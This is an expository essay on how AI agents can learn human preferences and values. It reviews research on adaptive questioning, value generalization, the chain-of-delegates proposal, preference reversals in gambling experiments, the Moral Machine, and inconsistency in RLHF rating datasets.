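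In the email task, predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information. This may have been chance, but some people had written rules they did not follow. One participant wrote that an address "should finish with .com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in .edu. The participant had probably not thought of universities when writing the rule. A question about an invented university address would have revealed this exception.

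GPT-4 chose its questions without an explicit measure of what it still needed to find out, and later systems have tried to add one. In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to simulate a person's possible answers, then used the simulations to find the question that would reduce uncertainty most. Their method beat others in opinion polling and student assessment.

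GUIDE combines conversation with the kind of utility function in the flight example. When someone types "I love volatility", a language model scores how strongly the remark bears on each factor the system tracks, such as tolerance for risk. The scores then change the weights of the 200 guesses, just as a choice between two portfolios would. If the person mentions a factor the system is not tracking, the system can add it. The layover model could not have added the traveller's meeting, even if she had mentioned it.

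Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five simulated investors, with 50 runs for each. They measured regret, which is how much worse the recommended portfolio is for the investor than the best of the 75 available. After one question, average regret was 0.28 for GUIDE and more than 0.65 for two systems from 2024. After five questions, GUIDE's regret had fallen to 0.04, over 90% lower than theirs, though it did not always stay that low. For two of the investors, a simpler version that only asked them to choose between portfolios did better over 15 questions, apparently because some of GUIDE's later questions worsened estimates that were already good.

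These results provide little evidence about whether GUIDE would suit real investors. A language model played all five investors in the test, and each had a hidden utility function that added up weighted features, the same form GUIDE assumes. The test therefore shows that GUIDE can find the right weights when its designers have guessed the right form, but in the flight example the form was the main thing in doubt.

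### Extending a few answers to everything else

Most of what a person cares about will never come up, however an agent asks its questions. De Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. He does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never found one there, so nothing he has done would reveal this to an AI system. Statistics about other people can help with music recommendations, but he argues that they will fail for very personal situations and for events that have never happened.

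His solution is to infer values from other values. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because people want to stay healthy and scorpions threaten that. In the same way, a woman called Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she doesn't want flu. De Font-Reaulx proposes that the value of an outcome *o* is

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + Impact(o, x₂) + …

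Here r(o) is how much the person values the outcome for its own sake, and each Impact term is the difference they expect the outcome to make to something else they care about. Suppose Miriam counts catching flu as a loss of 100 and believes a vaccination would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. Her expected loss would fall from 20 to 5, so the vaccination is worth 15 to her, even if she places no value on the injection itself.

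An ordinary utility function would record the 15 but not the reason for it. An agent with only the 15 would keep booking her vaccinations after she learned that she was immune and they no longer had any value to her. It also couldn't predict that she would like to avoid sitting next to someone with a cough.

This is a good argument for recording people's reasons, but de Font-Reaulx did not build a system that can find them. The scorpion is an easy case, because nearly everyone shares the underlying value. The traveller's 20-hour stop in Tokyo is harder, because people want very different things from a journey. The agent would also need to know what she believes. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what the agent should do for someone who smokes only because they falsely believe smoking is almost harmless.

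*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models infer the value behind a person's choices. In one example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take the time to explain treatments, and all of these doctors happen to practise family medicine. An assistant could conclude that the patient wants explanations or wants family doctors, because the choices fit both.

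The benchmark creates such coincidences between values and styles on purpose. A model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user, who always prefers, for example, an AI agent that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The model then predicts a choice in which the styles are swapped, so the agent that avoids harm uses informal language. If the model predicts that the user will still choose the agent that avoids harm, it has followed the value; otherwise, it has followed the style. The values are moral duties, such as keeping faith and repairing past wrongs, and broad social values, such as security and tradition.

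Across nine models and about 105,000 predictions, the models followed the value only 30% of the time, and none reached the 50% expected by chance. When the researchers told the models to look for the deeper value, the rate rose to 33%. When they asked the models to reason step by step, it fell to 25%, possibly because the models kept mentioning the style in their reasoning. The rate varied more with the value itself than with these instructions, and was highest for tradition, at 51%. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. All nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may be different for current ones.

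A low rate does not mean the models reasoned badly, because both interpretations fitted every example. People might not do much better without being told which value the user preferred. In one check, the researchers gave participants this information, and they predicted the value-based choice 91% of the time. The models also did well when they had it.

The number of examples barely changed the rate, which was 31% with the fewest examples and 30% with 20 or 40. This makes sense, because every example contained the same coincidence. An assistant could watch the patient choose 40 doctors and still not know why. It would learn much more by offering one choice between a surgeon who explains things well and a family doctor who doesn't. An agent should therefore look for features that always occur together in its records, and ask about cases that separate them.

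### Judging the far future one day at a time

The traveller can recognise a bad layover when she sees one, but some decisions have consequences that nobody alive today can judge, such as how a powerful AI system should shape the far future. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) proposed the chain of delegates, in which each person picks the next, for such decisions.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is mainly about getting an AI system to say truthfully what it knows about the world, including things its cameras don't show. The report considers only questions that people already understand and that have clear answers, such as "Is that really me on the camera, or an actor?" It leaves out questions like "Is this a good future?" because people may lack the concepts to answer them. For example, they may one day have to decide whether an alien form of life matters morally.

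The proposal replaces the big question with a series of small ones. The AI system considers several actions and predicts where each would leave the person in 24 hours. The person asks factual questions about these possible future selves and chooses the one they would most like to put in charge. They would probably pick a self who has eaten over one who has missed a meal, for example. Christiano and colleagues call this delegate H1. H1 then chooses H2 in the same way, H2 chooses H3, and so on for a long time. Since these people do not exist yet, the AI system has to predict their choices. It then takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best. A delegate can also choose another person, or a machine, if they think it would decide more wisely.

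In the flight example, an equation extended the traveller's answers from 4 hours to 20. Here, a chain of people extends the original person's judgment, and each of them can learn things and change their mind. But the proposal assumes that it is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy in the meantime, that the delegates are basically sensible, and that people will accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for them to work out what they want. Christiano and colleagues offer the proposal as a rough illustration and do not claim it is necessarily desirable.

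Small errors can add up. If each handover had a 1% chance of going wrong, daily handovers would have less than a 3% chance of lasting a year without a mistake. Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary life carries the same risk, because people's choices today always affect who they will be tomorrow. That is true, but people in ordinary life can notice and correct mistakes. Delegates could do this too, but only if the AI system predicted that they would.

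Another danger is manipulation that takes longer than a day to show. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement that seems to have done no harm after 24 hours but, five years later, leads the viewer to devote their life to making paperclips. They suggest comparing many futures that look equally good to the person today. In almost all of them, the person saw a different advertisement and doesn't care about paperclips, so the AI system should distrust the one future where they do. This defence fails if the unusual future is the healthy one. For example, if most changes to the air would slowly drive people mad, the average future self would be mad. The AI system would then need another rule, such as keeping people in conditions like those they evolved in.

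Some readers of the report raised the more basic objection that factual answers may not contain the values needed to extend them. They imagined a system that learns from cases people fully understand, can always answer at least one new case, and never wrongly says yes. It could add its new answers to the original ones and learn from the larger set. By repeating this, it might extend a human concept far beyond anything people understand.

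Facts often cannot settle how a concept applies to an unfamiliar case. One of the objectors had been at a paragliding event that treated licensed and unlicensed pilots differently when a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. To decide which group this pilot belonged in, the organisers had to consider why they had separated the groups, because knowing who had a licence did not settle it. In another example, a machine turns things into mirror images of themselves, down to their molecules. A mirrored diamond would be as good as the original, but a mirrored dog would look healthy and then starve because its body could not use ordinary food. A system taught only to recognise a healthy dog might approve the procedure.

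The system could refuse to judge unfamiliar cases, but then it would need a way to identify which differences matter. Moving a diamond to another shelf, for example, is a change that people don't mind. The objectors therefore asked how a system could learn what people care about if all its training answers were about facts. They hoped to prove that it could not, but did not find a proof.

Other readers replied that repeating the process cannot create information. A system that learns from its own conclusions still has only the original answers and its starting assumptions, so it should become less certain as its conclusions get further from them. The objectors largely agreed, since they had meant to show that a guarantee of never being wrong was unreasonable. Their objection is therefore weaker against systems that express doubt, but this doesn't establish how far such systems can get from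 the original answers before they are too uncertain to be useful.

A second reply was that the system can label some cases ambiguous and choose plans that lead to clear ones. Christiano and colleagues similarly argue that if it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. This approach works well for avoiding disasters, but it helps less with choosing between two futures in which everyone is clearly alive and well, or when people fail to ask whether the dog will be able to eat.

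The delegation proposal also gets some information about values from the delegates' preferences, so it does not depend on facts alone. But only the first of these preferences comes from a living person. The AI system would have to predict the rest from general knowledge about people. Christiano and colleagues answer that the system would not need to predict distant delegates in detail, because it could keep people safe, gather resources and influence for them, and let them decide how to use these once they know what they want. This version is more plausible because it relies much less on inferred values. It also leaves the hardest decisions to people who will exist by then, which avoids some of the moral objections to obeying a predicted self.

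## How much does the form of the question change the answer?

An agent can find out how much the traveller minds a layover by offering her two tickets and seeing which she takes, or by asking her the most she would pay to avoid the wait. If she has a settled view, the choice of method shouldn't matter. Procedure invariance is the requirement that equivalent ways of asking about the same options give the same ranking. An agent that fits a utility function to someone's answers relies on this, because the function scores the flights without accounting for how the agent asked about them.

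People often violate procedure invariance, and some of the clearest evidence comes from simple bets.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets. Each pair contained a safe bet, with a high chance of winning a small amount, and a long shot, with a lower chance of winning more. This was one of the pairs:

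| | If it wins | If it loses | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of gaining $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of gaining $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

The expected value of a bet is its average result over many plays. For the long shot, it is 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2, or $3.94.

The students first chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. A student who would rather play the safe bet should want more money for giving it up. These were the results for six pairs, as shares of all answers:

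| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

When students chose the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 83% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

Suppose two agents use the Bradley–Terry model to learn these students' preferences, one from their choices and the other from the prices they set. The students chose the safe bet 51% of the time, so the first agent would score the two kinds of bet almost equally. They priced the long shot higher 88% of the time, so the second agent would score the long shot about two points above the safe bet.

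The conflict is clearer in a single person. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had chosen a safe bet over a long shot all three times. He had priced the safe bet at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. An agent that learned from his choices would always get him the safe bet, while one that learned from his prices would always get him the long shot. Asking him more questions of the same kind would only make each agent more confident.

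Careless mistakes cannot explain the pattern. Suppose the students truly preferred the safe bet in a share *p* of cases, and sometimes made mistakes when choosing or pricing. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that the four shares in the table would then determine p(1 − p), however often the students made mistakes. The result is 0.295, but p(1 − p) can never exceed 0.25, so no value of *p* fits the data. The students weren't indifferent between the bets either, since they rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they reversed them.

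Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use different methods to price a bet and to choose between bets. Someone naming a price starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. The adjustment needed is small for a safe bet but large for a long shot. On average, students priced the safe bets 7 cents below their expected value and the long shots $3.56 above it. A choice has no such starting point, so the odds and the possible loss can count for more. One student said he had looked at the odds when choosing but only at the points when pricing.

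A second experiment, with 49 pairs, supported this explanation. Students chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger possible loss and 34% of the time when it carried the smaller one. The size of the loss had no such effect on their prices, while the size of the possible win affected their prices but not their choices. Students in this experiment named the most they would pay to play each bet, and reversals were less common, at 27% of answers. Buying prices are a weaker test of procedure invariance than selling prices. Paying for a bet changes what a person stands to win and lose, so standard theory allows some reversals with buying prices but none with selling prices.

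### Attempts to remove the effect

Imaginary bets give people little reason to think hard, so Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested 14 students individually for real money. To encourage honest prices, the experimenter spun a roulette wheel to produce an offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, he sold the bet for the amount offered, and otherwise he played it. Naming a price above or below what the bet was worth to him could only hurt him, by losing him a good sale or making him sell for too little. The students made every choice and named every price three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last. They still chose the safe bet and priced the long shot higher in 32% of cases, and did the opposite in 5%.

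The experimenter then interviewed 11 students who had reversed and pressed them to change their answers. Six changed at least one after a little persuasion. Three changed only when the experimenter explained how she could use their answers to take their points. At the prices given by the student above, she could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and buy that back for 400. He would be 150 points poorer and own neither bet, and she could repeat the trades. The last two students refused to change anything, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

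Lichtenstein and Slovic did not conclude that these students were irrational. A rough method of pricing saves effort, and few people meet someone who sets out to exploit it. But an agent that learned from both kinds of answer could exploit its principal by accident. It could buy the long shot for him at the price he named, then swap it for the bet he would choose, which he had priced lower.

In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also reported reversals among casino patrons, including for bets that lose money on average. Economists were sceptical, because standard theory assumes that a person's choices and the prices they set reflect the same preferences. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott reported experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to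 economics". Reversals persisted despite all their changes to the method (Collins and James, 2015). Grether and Plott even observed more reversals when money was at stake, although economists have since questioned the measure used for that comparison.

### Choosing, matching and rating

The effect also occurs outside gambling. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) compared choosing with matching, in which a person fills in a missing number to make two options equally attractive.

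Suppose the traveller can take a 24-hour journey for $1,500 or a 45-hour journey for $1,300, and time matters more to her than money. Asked to choose, she takes the shorter journey. The agent could instead hide the shorter journey's price and ask what price would make the two journeys equally good. If she says $1,450, her answer implies that at $1,500 the shorter journey is worse than the longer one, which contradicts her choice.

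People tend to favour the option that is better on the most important attribute more often when they choose than when they match. Psychologists call this the prominence effect. A likely reason is that people can choose by a simple rule, such as taking the option that is better on that attribute, but to match, they have to work out how much of one thing they would trade for another.

*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extends the comparison to other kinds of question. When people said how strongly they preferred one option to the other, the most important attribute influenced their answers about as much as it influenced their choices. When they put a money value on each option, their answers were closer to those from matching tasks. Ratings on a scale fell in between.

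This matters for AI training because some datasets record which of two answers a person preferred, while others record a score for each answer. If the prominence effect carries over, a model trained on choices would give more weight to whatever people consider most important, such as accuracy, and less to things like tone, than a model trained on scores would. The experiments used options that differed on two attributes, such as price and quality, so we can't infer from them how large the difference would be for long pieces of text.

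A difference between people's answers in choice and matching tasks does not show which method is right. A choice may neglect something the person cares about, and a price given in a matching task may come from arithmetic the person would never use in life. Without a reason to trust one method more, an agent that asks in only one way treats the effect of its designers' question format as part of the person's values.

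### Leaving an answer off the list

The answers a question allows can also affect the result. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used an online game about a self-driving car that cannot avoid killing someone. In one example, the brakes fail. If the car stays on course, it kills three elderly people crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers, one of them a boy. Players saw 13 such accidents in a session and clicked on the outcome they preferred in each.

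The game varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. Players from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions. Because each accident mixed several factors, Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor changes a character's chance of being spared, averaged over the other factors. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than elderly ones, as would happen if players spared the young about three times in four.

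These results conflicted with a 2017 ruling by a German ethics commission that self-driving cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues did not think policymakers had to follow public opinion, but warned that those who gave children no special status would face a strong backlash when a car sacrificed a child.

Players of the Moral Machine could not say that the car should ignore age. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this mattered by asking 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how cars should be programmed, with a separate question for each of eight factors. A random half had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men, and they gave much the same answers as the Moral Machine's players. The other half could also choose to treat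 the lives of men and women equally.

When forced to choose, 87.7% of participants would save the women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% picked it. About 80% picked equal treatment when the choice was between children and elderly people. It was the most popular answer to every one of the eight questions except whether to save more people or fewer.

The contrast on gender is especially informative because the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random. Nearly everyone who was forced to choose would presumably have preferred equal treatment if offered it. Random picking would have split them about evenly, but 87.7% chose to save women, perhaps out of custom or chivalry. A Bradley–Terry model would convert that into a score almost two points higher for saving women, even though hardly anyone wanted cars to take gender into account.

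Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the game that forces people to choose between black and white pedestrians. The answers might reveal a racial bias, but this would not mean that people wanted cars to act on it.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues replied that the third option had an unfair advantage. The first two options used the word "kill", but the third referred only to treating lives equally. It could just as accurately have been worded to have the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They pointed out that Bigman and Gray had used more neutral wording in a second study, in which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. With that wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

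This shows that the wording mattered, but it doesn't make the forced choices a reliable guide to what people wanted. Even with the new wording, 92.6% of the 843 participants in the second study wanted the car to ignore gender, 88.8% fitness and 84.7% social status. Answers about pedestrians who broke the law changed more, and 53.1% of participants now preferred to spare those who obeyed it. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 people preferred to allow on the road a car that considered only things like the number of people at risk, rather than one that also considered their personal features.

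Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from sliders, one for each factor, that players could adjust after the 13 accidents. For example, players could move the age slider towards a baby or an elderly person, or leave it in the middle to treat both equally. Among the 585,531 players who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for people crossing legally remained strong. For gender and fitness, the most common position was equal treatment. The sliders clearly conflicted with the accidents only on social status, where players had tended to save high-status characters but set the slider to equality.

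The sliders used no loaded words, but each one started at the computer's estimate of the player's preference, based on the choices the player had just made. About two-thirds of these players left at least one slider where it started. Awad and colleagues got similar results when they counted only the sliders that players had moved, which is a better test. But someone who starts from a suggested position may still move the slider too little, just as students who started from the amount to win lowered their prices too little.

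People want to save more lives whichever method researchers use, and most don't want gender, fitness or status to count when the method lets them say so. The results for age differ between methods. Awad and colleagues consider two explanations for the remaining differences. The methods may measure different aspects of one stable set of preferences, or people's preferences may be fragmented and not yet settled.

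### Telling a preference from a reply

Companies that train AI systems rarely ask the same person about the same thing twice, so they usually cannot detect this kind of instability. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for it in two datasets used in aligning language models. Participants in PRISM scored answers from AI systems, while those in PluriHarms scored how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. In both datasets, some people scored the same or very similar material more than once.

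Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response, each of which calls for different treatment. They give these examples from PRISM, in which the scores in each row come from one person judging the same AI answer on different occasions:

| Kind of response | Scores given by one person | What designers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference and answers because the task requires it | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Leave it out or give it less weight |
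| Constructed preference: the person assembles a view while answering | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact: the person misreads the material or the task | A reply that only repeated the user's question: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or check who is doing it |
| Genuine preference, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

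The idea of a non-attitude comes from political surveys. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people were asked the same question about an issue again months later, many gave answers almost unrelated to their first ones. They seemed to have no opinion on the issue but answered anyway.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests. A researcher can repeat a question later, reword it, swap the order of the options, or ask other questions about the same value. Someone who changes their answer when asked the same question again may have no attitude on the matter. An answer that changes with the wording suggests a constructed preference, while one that changes with the order of the options suggests that the person is hurrying or confused. If someone's answers to related questions are inconsistent, they may have no clear position on the underlying value.

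For scores from 0 to 100, the result of the first test is

consistency over time = (repeated items scored within 15 points of each other) / (all repeated items)

With two-option questions, the test instead measures the share of identical answers, and a person who guessed every time would score about 0.5. Designers could combine the tests into a reliability score and use it to weight each person's answers when training a reward model.

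None of these tests can detect when people interpret the question differently from one another but each answer consistently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Both would pass every test, and an average of their scores would measure neither quality. To find such differences, researchers have to interview people about what they meant or look for patterns across groups.

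In PRISM, the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to about 20% of the pairs of near-identical items. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the question, answer and AI model were all the same. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These figures do not show how common each kind of response is in the whole dataset, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent scores. They also had to judge whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the material. They decided that nobody could have a preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 inconsistent scores for greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes.

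PluriHarms compared each person's scores for requests that differed in wording but that it treated as asking for the same thing. The scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to increase its power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. These look equally dangerous to anyone who understands them, but someone who knows little about reactors might notice the danger only in the request that mentions alarms. In another pair, one request was about the degrees of senior executives at Goldman Sachs and the other was about the education of its chief executive. These are less clearly equivalent, because the second concerns an identifiable person.

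In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the participants also gave harm scores that were 13.2 points lower on average than those of the more consistent half. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent people, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. The paper's abstract describes the 13.2 points as the effect of removing these people, but the analysis compares the two halves. If each half had supplied the same number of scores, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only 6.6 points.

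Even so, a change in almost one verdict in five is large. The Bradley–Terry model would not correct for it, because the model treats inconsistency as random error that tends to cancel out over many answers, and an error that usually runs in one direction does not. Models with a separate setting for each person could allow for some of this, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such models would still treat a person with no view as someone who has a view but gives very noisy answers.

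The link between consistency and severity doesn't by itself justify removing inconsistent people, because part of it may come from the scale. Someone who scores almost every request near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, while someone who thinks that many requests are harmless and a few are terrible has much more. If so, removing inconsistent people would also remove some who make finer distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would produce better reward models. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so designers could not avoid the problem by recruiting a different kind of person.

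### When the form of the question matters less

Most answers in these datasets did not change much. About 80% of the near-identical pairs in PRISM passed the 15-point test, as did most of the reworded pairs in PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues expect answers to be reliable when people agree on what they are judging, already have a lasting view of it, and can express that view through the question. Many comparisons between a clearly good AI answer and a clearly bad one probably meet these conditions. The traveller's choice between a short flight and a long one at the same price should too, since the traveller would choose the short flight however the question was sensibly asked.

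The form of the question can matter even when the options aren't almost equal. Lichtenstein and Slovic used bets worth between $1.40 and $4.45, and students overpriced the long shots by $3.56 on average. An error that large could hide a real difference between two bets.

Familiarity also helps. People who have bought something many times usually know roughly what it is worth to them, and the children who chose between chocolate brands they knew were hard to fool with a swap. When an issue is complex and new, small changes in a question can affect answers much more. But the casino patrons were used to gambling and still reversed their preferences, so familiarity is not always enough.

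People may also need to see the consequences of their answers. *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox, 1996) tested the effects of incentives, repetition and feedback, in and outside markets. According to Collins and James, Grether had helped to find conditions that made preference reversals less common, seventeen years after the failed attempt to discredit them. Repeated auctions have had a similar effect. People's opening prices for bets conflict with their choices in the usual way, but by the end of the auction the reversals involve much smaller sums, probably because someone who asks too much for a long shot keeps failing to sell it and lowers the price.

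An agent that books flights every month can give its principal this kind of experience. She can find out what a six-hour wait is like and answer differently next time. Few people get to practise deciding whom a car should kill or how they want to die, so the most important answers are often the least stabilised by feedback.

For such questions, an agent could at least ask in two forms and check whether the answers agree. If the traveller chooses the shorter journey but names a price that favours the longer one, the agent can show her the conflict before it buys anything. Six of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students resolved conflicts in their own answers after a short conversation with an experimenter. But the experimenter had set out to change their minds, so their new answers may partly reflect her influence.

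## Are values found by asking, or made by it?

The students who changed their answers after talking to Lichtenstein and Slovic's experimenter may have recognized a preference they already had, or she may have given them a new one. It is impossible to tell which from their new answers alone.

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) quotes a joke about three baseball umpires that Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler used to sort theories of value. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them. This matches the view that a preference, like a body temperature, exists whether or not anyone measures it, and that people report it with some error. The second calls pitches as they are, which matches the view that people know their preferences as they know the multiplication table. That view is hard to believe after the reversal experiments. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them,"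 which matches the view that there is often no preference until somebody asks.

### Settled preferences and assembled ones

The best-known defence of the view that values are found by asking comes from Charles Plott, one of the two economists who tried and failed to eliminate preference reversals in 1979. *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that everyone has coherent preferences, but people facing an unfamiliar task make mistakes that hide them. Plott argued that with enough practice and a good enough reason to care, people make "considered choices" that reflect those preferences.

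Slovic agrees with the third umpire, as do the psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson. They think that people facing an important, complex or unfamiliar decision, such as one about a job or an operation, assemble a preference on the spot rather than read it from a "master list". People use whatever shortcuts suit the task. They might ignore small differences, go by the most important attribute, or make the decision easier by thinking of an extra consideration that favours one option. Simon et al. (2008) add that people's preferences change while they are still deciding.

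Both sides expect beginners to give erratic answers, and both can accept that the answers become stable with practice. They disagree about whether the kind of practice affects which answers people settle on. If practice uncovers a preference that already exists, a person should settle on the same answers whatever kind of practice they get. If people assemble preferences from what the task brings to mind, different kinds of practice could leave them with different but stable preferences.

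The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected that Plott used psychology only to explain mistakes, as if good choices needed no explanation. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, recounts how Kahneman compared choice to eyesight. People overestimate distances in fog because they treat blur as a sign of distance, but the same cue helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day. A science of vision that explained only illusions would miss this. This is a good argument about how to do psychology, but it does not show that people lack settled preferences. The distance to a hill does not depend on how the eye estimates it, and Plott could say that what a person wants is likewise independent of how they judge it.

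Whether values are found or made may also depend on the question being asked. In a 1991 article, *Value Elicitation*, Baruch Fischhoff placed theories of value on a continuum. At one end, people have articulated values, meaning a ready answer to any question about what they want. At the other, they have only basic values, such as health or fairness, and must work out from these what they think about anything more specific. In the middle, people have firm views on parts of an issue but need help working out what those views imply for the whole. Fischhoff expected people to have articulated values when an issue is familiar, they have lived with the consequences and they have had a chance to discuss it.

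The traveller probably has an articulated view about paying $50 more for an identical flight. She may never have thought about a 20-hour stop in Tokyo, and would then have to work out her answer from what she knows about her sleep, her budget and her curiosity. An agent that wrongly assumes she already has a view on the stop will record an improvised answer as a fact about her. It may also mistake a settled view for an open question, start a long discussion and talk her out of her view.

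### How a question can produce a price

Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed query theory, a detailed account of how people assemble a preference, and tested it in *Aspects of Endowment* (2007). They started from a familiar experiment in which researchers give some people a coffee mug and ask what they would sell it for. Others get no mug and choose between a mug and various sums of money, which shows how much money they value as much as the mug. Sellers typically ask for at least twice that amount, even though the two prices should be about the same, since both groups will go home with either a mug or cash.

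The usual explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one would enjoy gaining it. Query theory explains the gap by the order in which people think. To price the mug, a person silently asks questions such as "Why would I want this mug?" and "Why would I rather have the money?" They answer these one at a time, and the first gets the fullest answer because recalling one set of reasons makes it harder to recall the other. Similarly, the business students who saw sample objectives left out more of their own. Owners tend to start with reasons to keep the mug. People without one are more likely to start with the money, so they think of fewer good things about the mug and price it lower.

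To test this, the researchers asked people to list their thoughts as they decided, and scored the order:

order score = 2 × (median position of reasons against the mug − median position of reasons for it) / (number of reasons)

Suppose someone lists two reasons for the mug and then two against. The reasons for it are in positions 1 and 2, so their median position is 1.5, and the median for the reasons against it is 3.5. The score is 2 × (3.5 − 1.5) / 4, or 1, the highest possible. Someone who listed the reasons against it first would score −1. Sellers averaged 0.62 and the others 0.26. People without a mug also tended to start with its good points, but less consistently than sellers.

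The price people had in mind could have caused the difference in order, so the researchers also controlled the order themselves. When they had people consider the two questions in the reverse of their usual order, the gap in prices disappeared. When they varied the order among people who did not own the mug, a similar gap appeared. This is strong evidence that the order of a person's thoughts can change what they will pay, and anyone who writes a questionnaire influences that order.

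These experiments are weaker evidence that the questioner creates values. Participants recalled reasons they already had, such as liking the mug's colour or needing the cash, and only the balance between those reasons depended on the order in which they recalled them. Query theory therefore falls near the middle of Fischhoff's continuum, with people's reasons fairly settled but their overall valuation unsettled. It also suggests that an agent could reduce the effect of order by asking for reasons to pay for a shorter layover and reasons not to before asking what it is worth, and by varying which it asks for first.

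### Does practice uncover a preference?

Plott's hypothesis makes its clearest predictions about markets, where people repeat the same decision and lose money by getting it wrong. Repeated auctions do reduce some inconsistencies, and often shrink the gap between buying and selling prices. In the field experiment reported in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, List gave people market experience and found that this alone could remove the gap, so the effect is not just due to consistent people becoming traders.

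*Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, tries to separate two explanations for such results. People may be learning to act on preferences they already had. Or they may be unsure what something is worth to them, so their valuations drift towards the last price they saw, an effect the paper calls shaping.

Jack Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Richard Thaler ran repeated auctions for coffee mugs, with ten people bidding in each. In one version, the second-highest bid set the price, so most people saw a price above their own bid, and buyers' bids rose over the rounds. In another, the ninth-highest bid set the price, so most people saw a price below their own bid, and buyers' bids fell. Selling prices moved in the opposite direction each time, so the gap between buying and selling prices shrank in the first version and widened in the second. A researcher who had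 run only the first version might have concluded that people were discovering what a mug was worth to them.

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, designed an auction to avoid this problem. They put 175 students into groups of five or seven and used the middle valuation in each group to set the price, so that bids drifting towards the price would not raise or lower the typical bid. The students bought and sold a safe bet (an 81% chance of winning £4) and a long shot (a 19% chance of winning £18). They repeated each auction six times and, at the end, chose between the two bets.

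The gap between buying and selling prices shrank as Plott would expect. By the sixth round, the market prices for buying and selling no longer differed reliably, although individual students still asked for more than they bid. Preference reversals hardly changed:

| Number of students, out of 175 | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet, set a higher selling price for the long shot | 49 | 42 |
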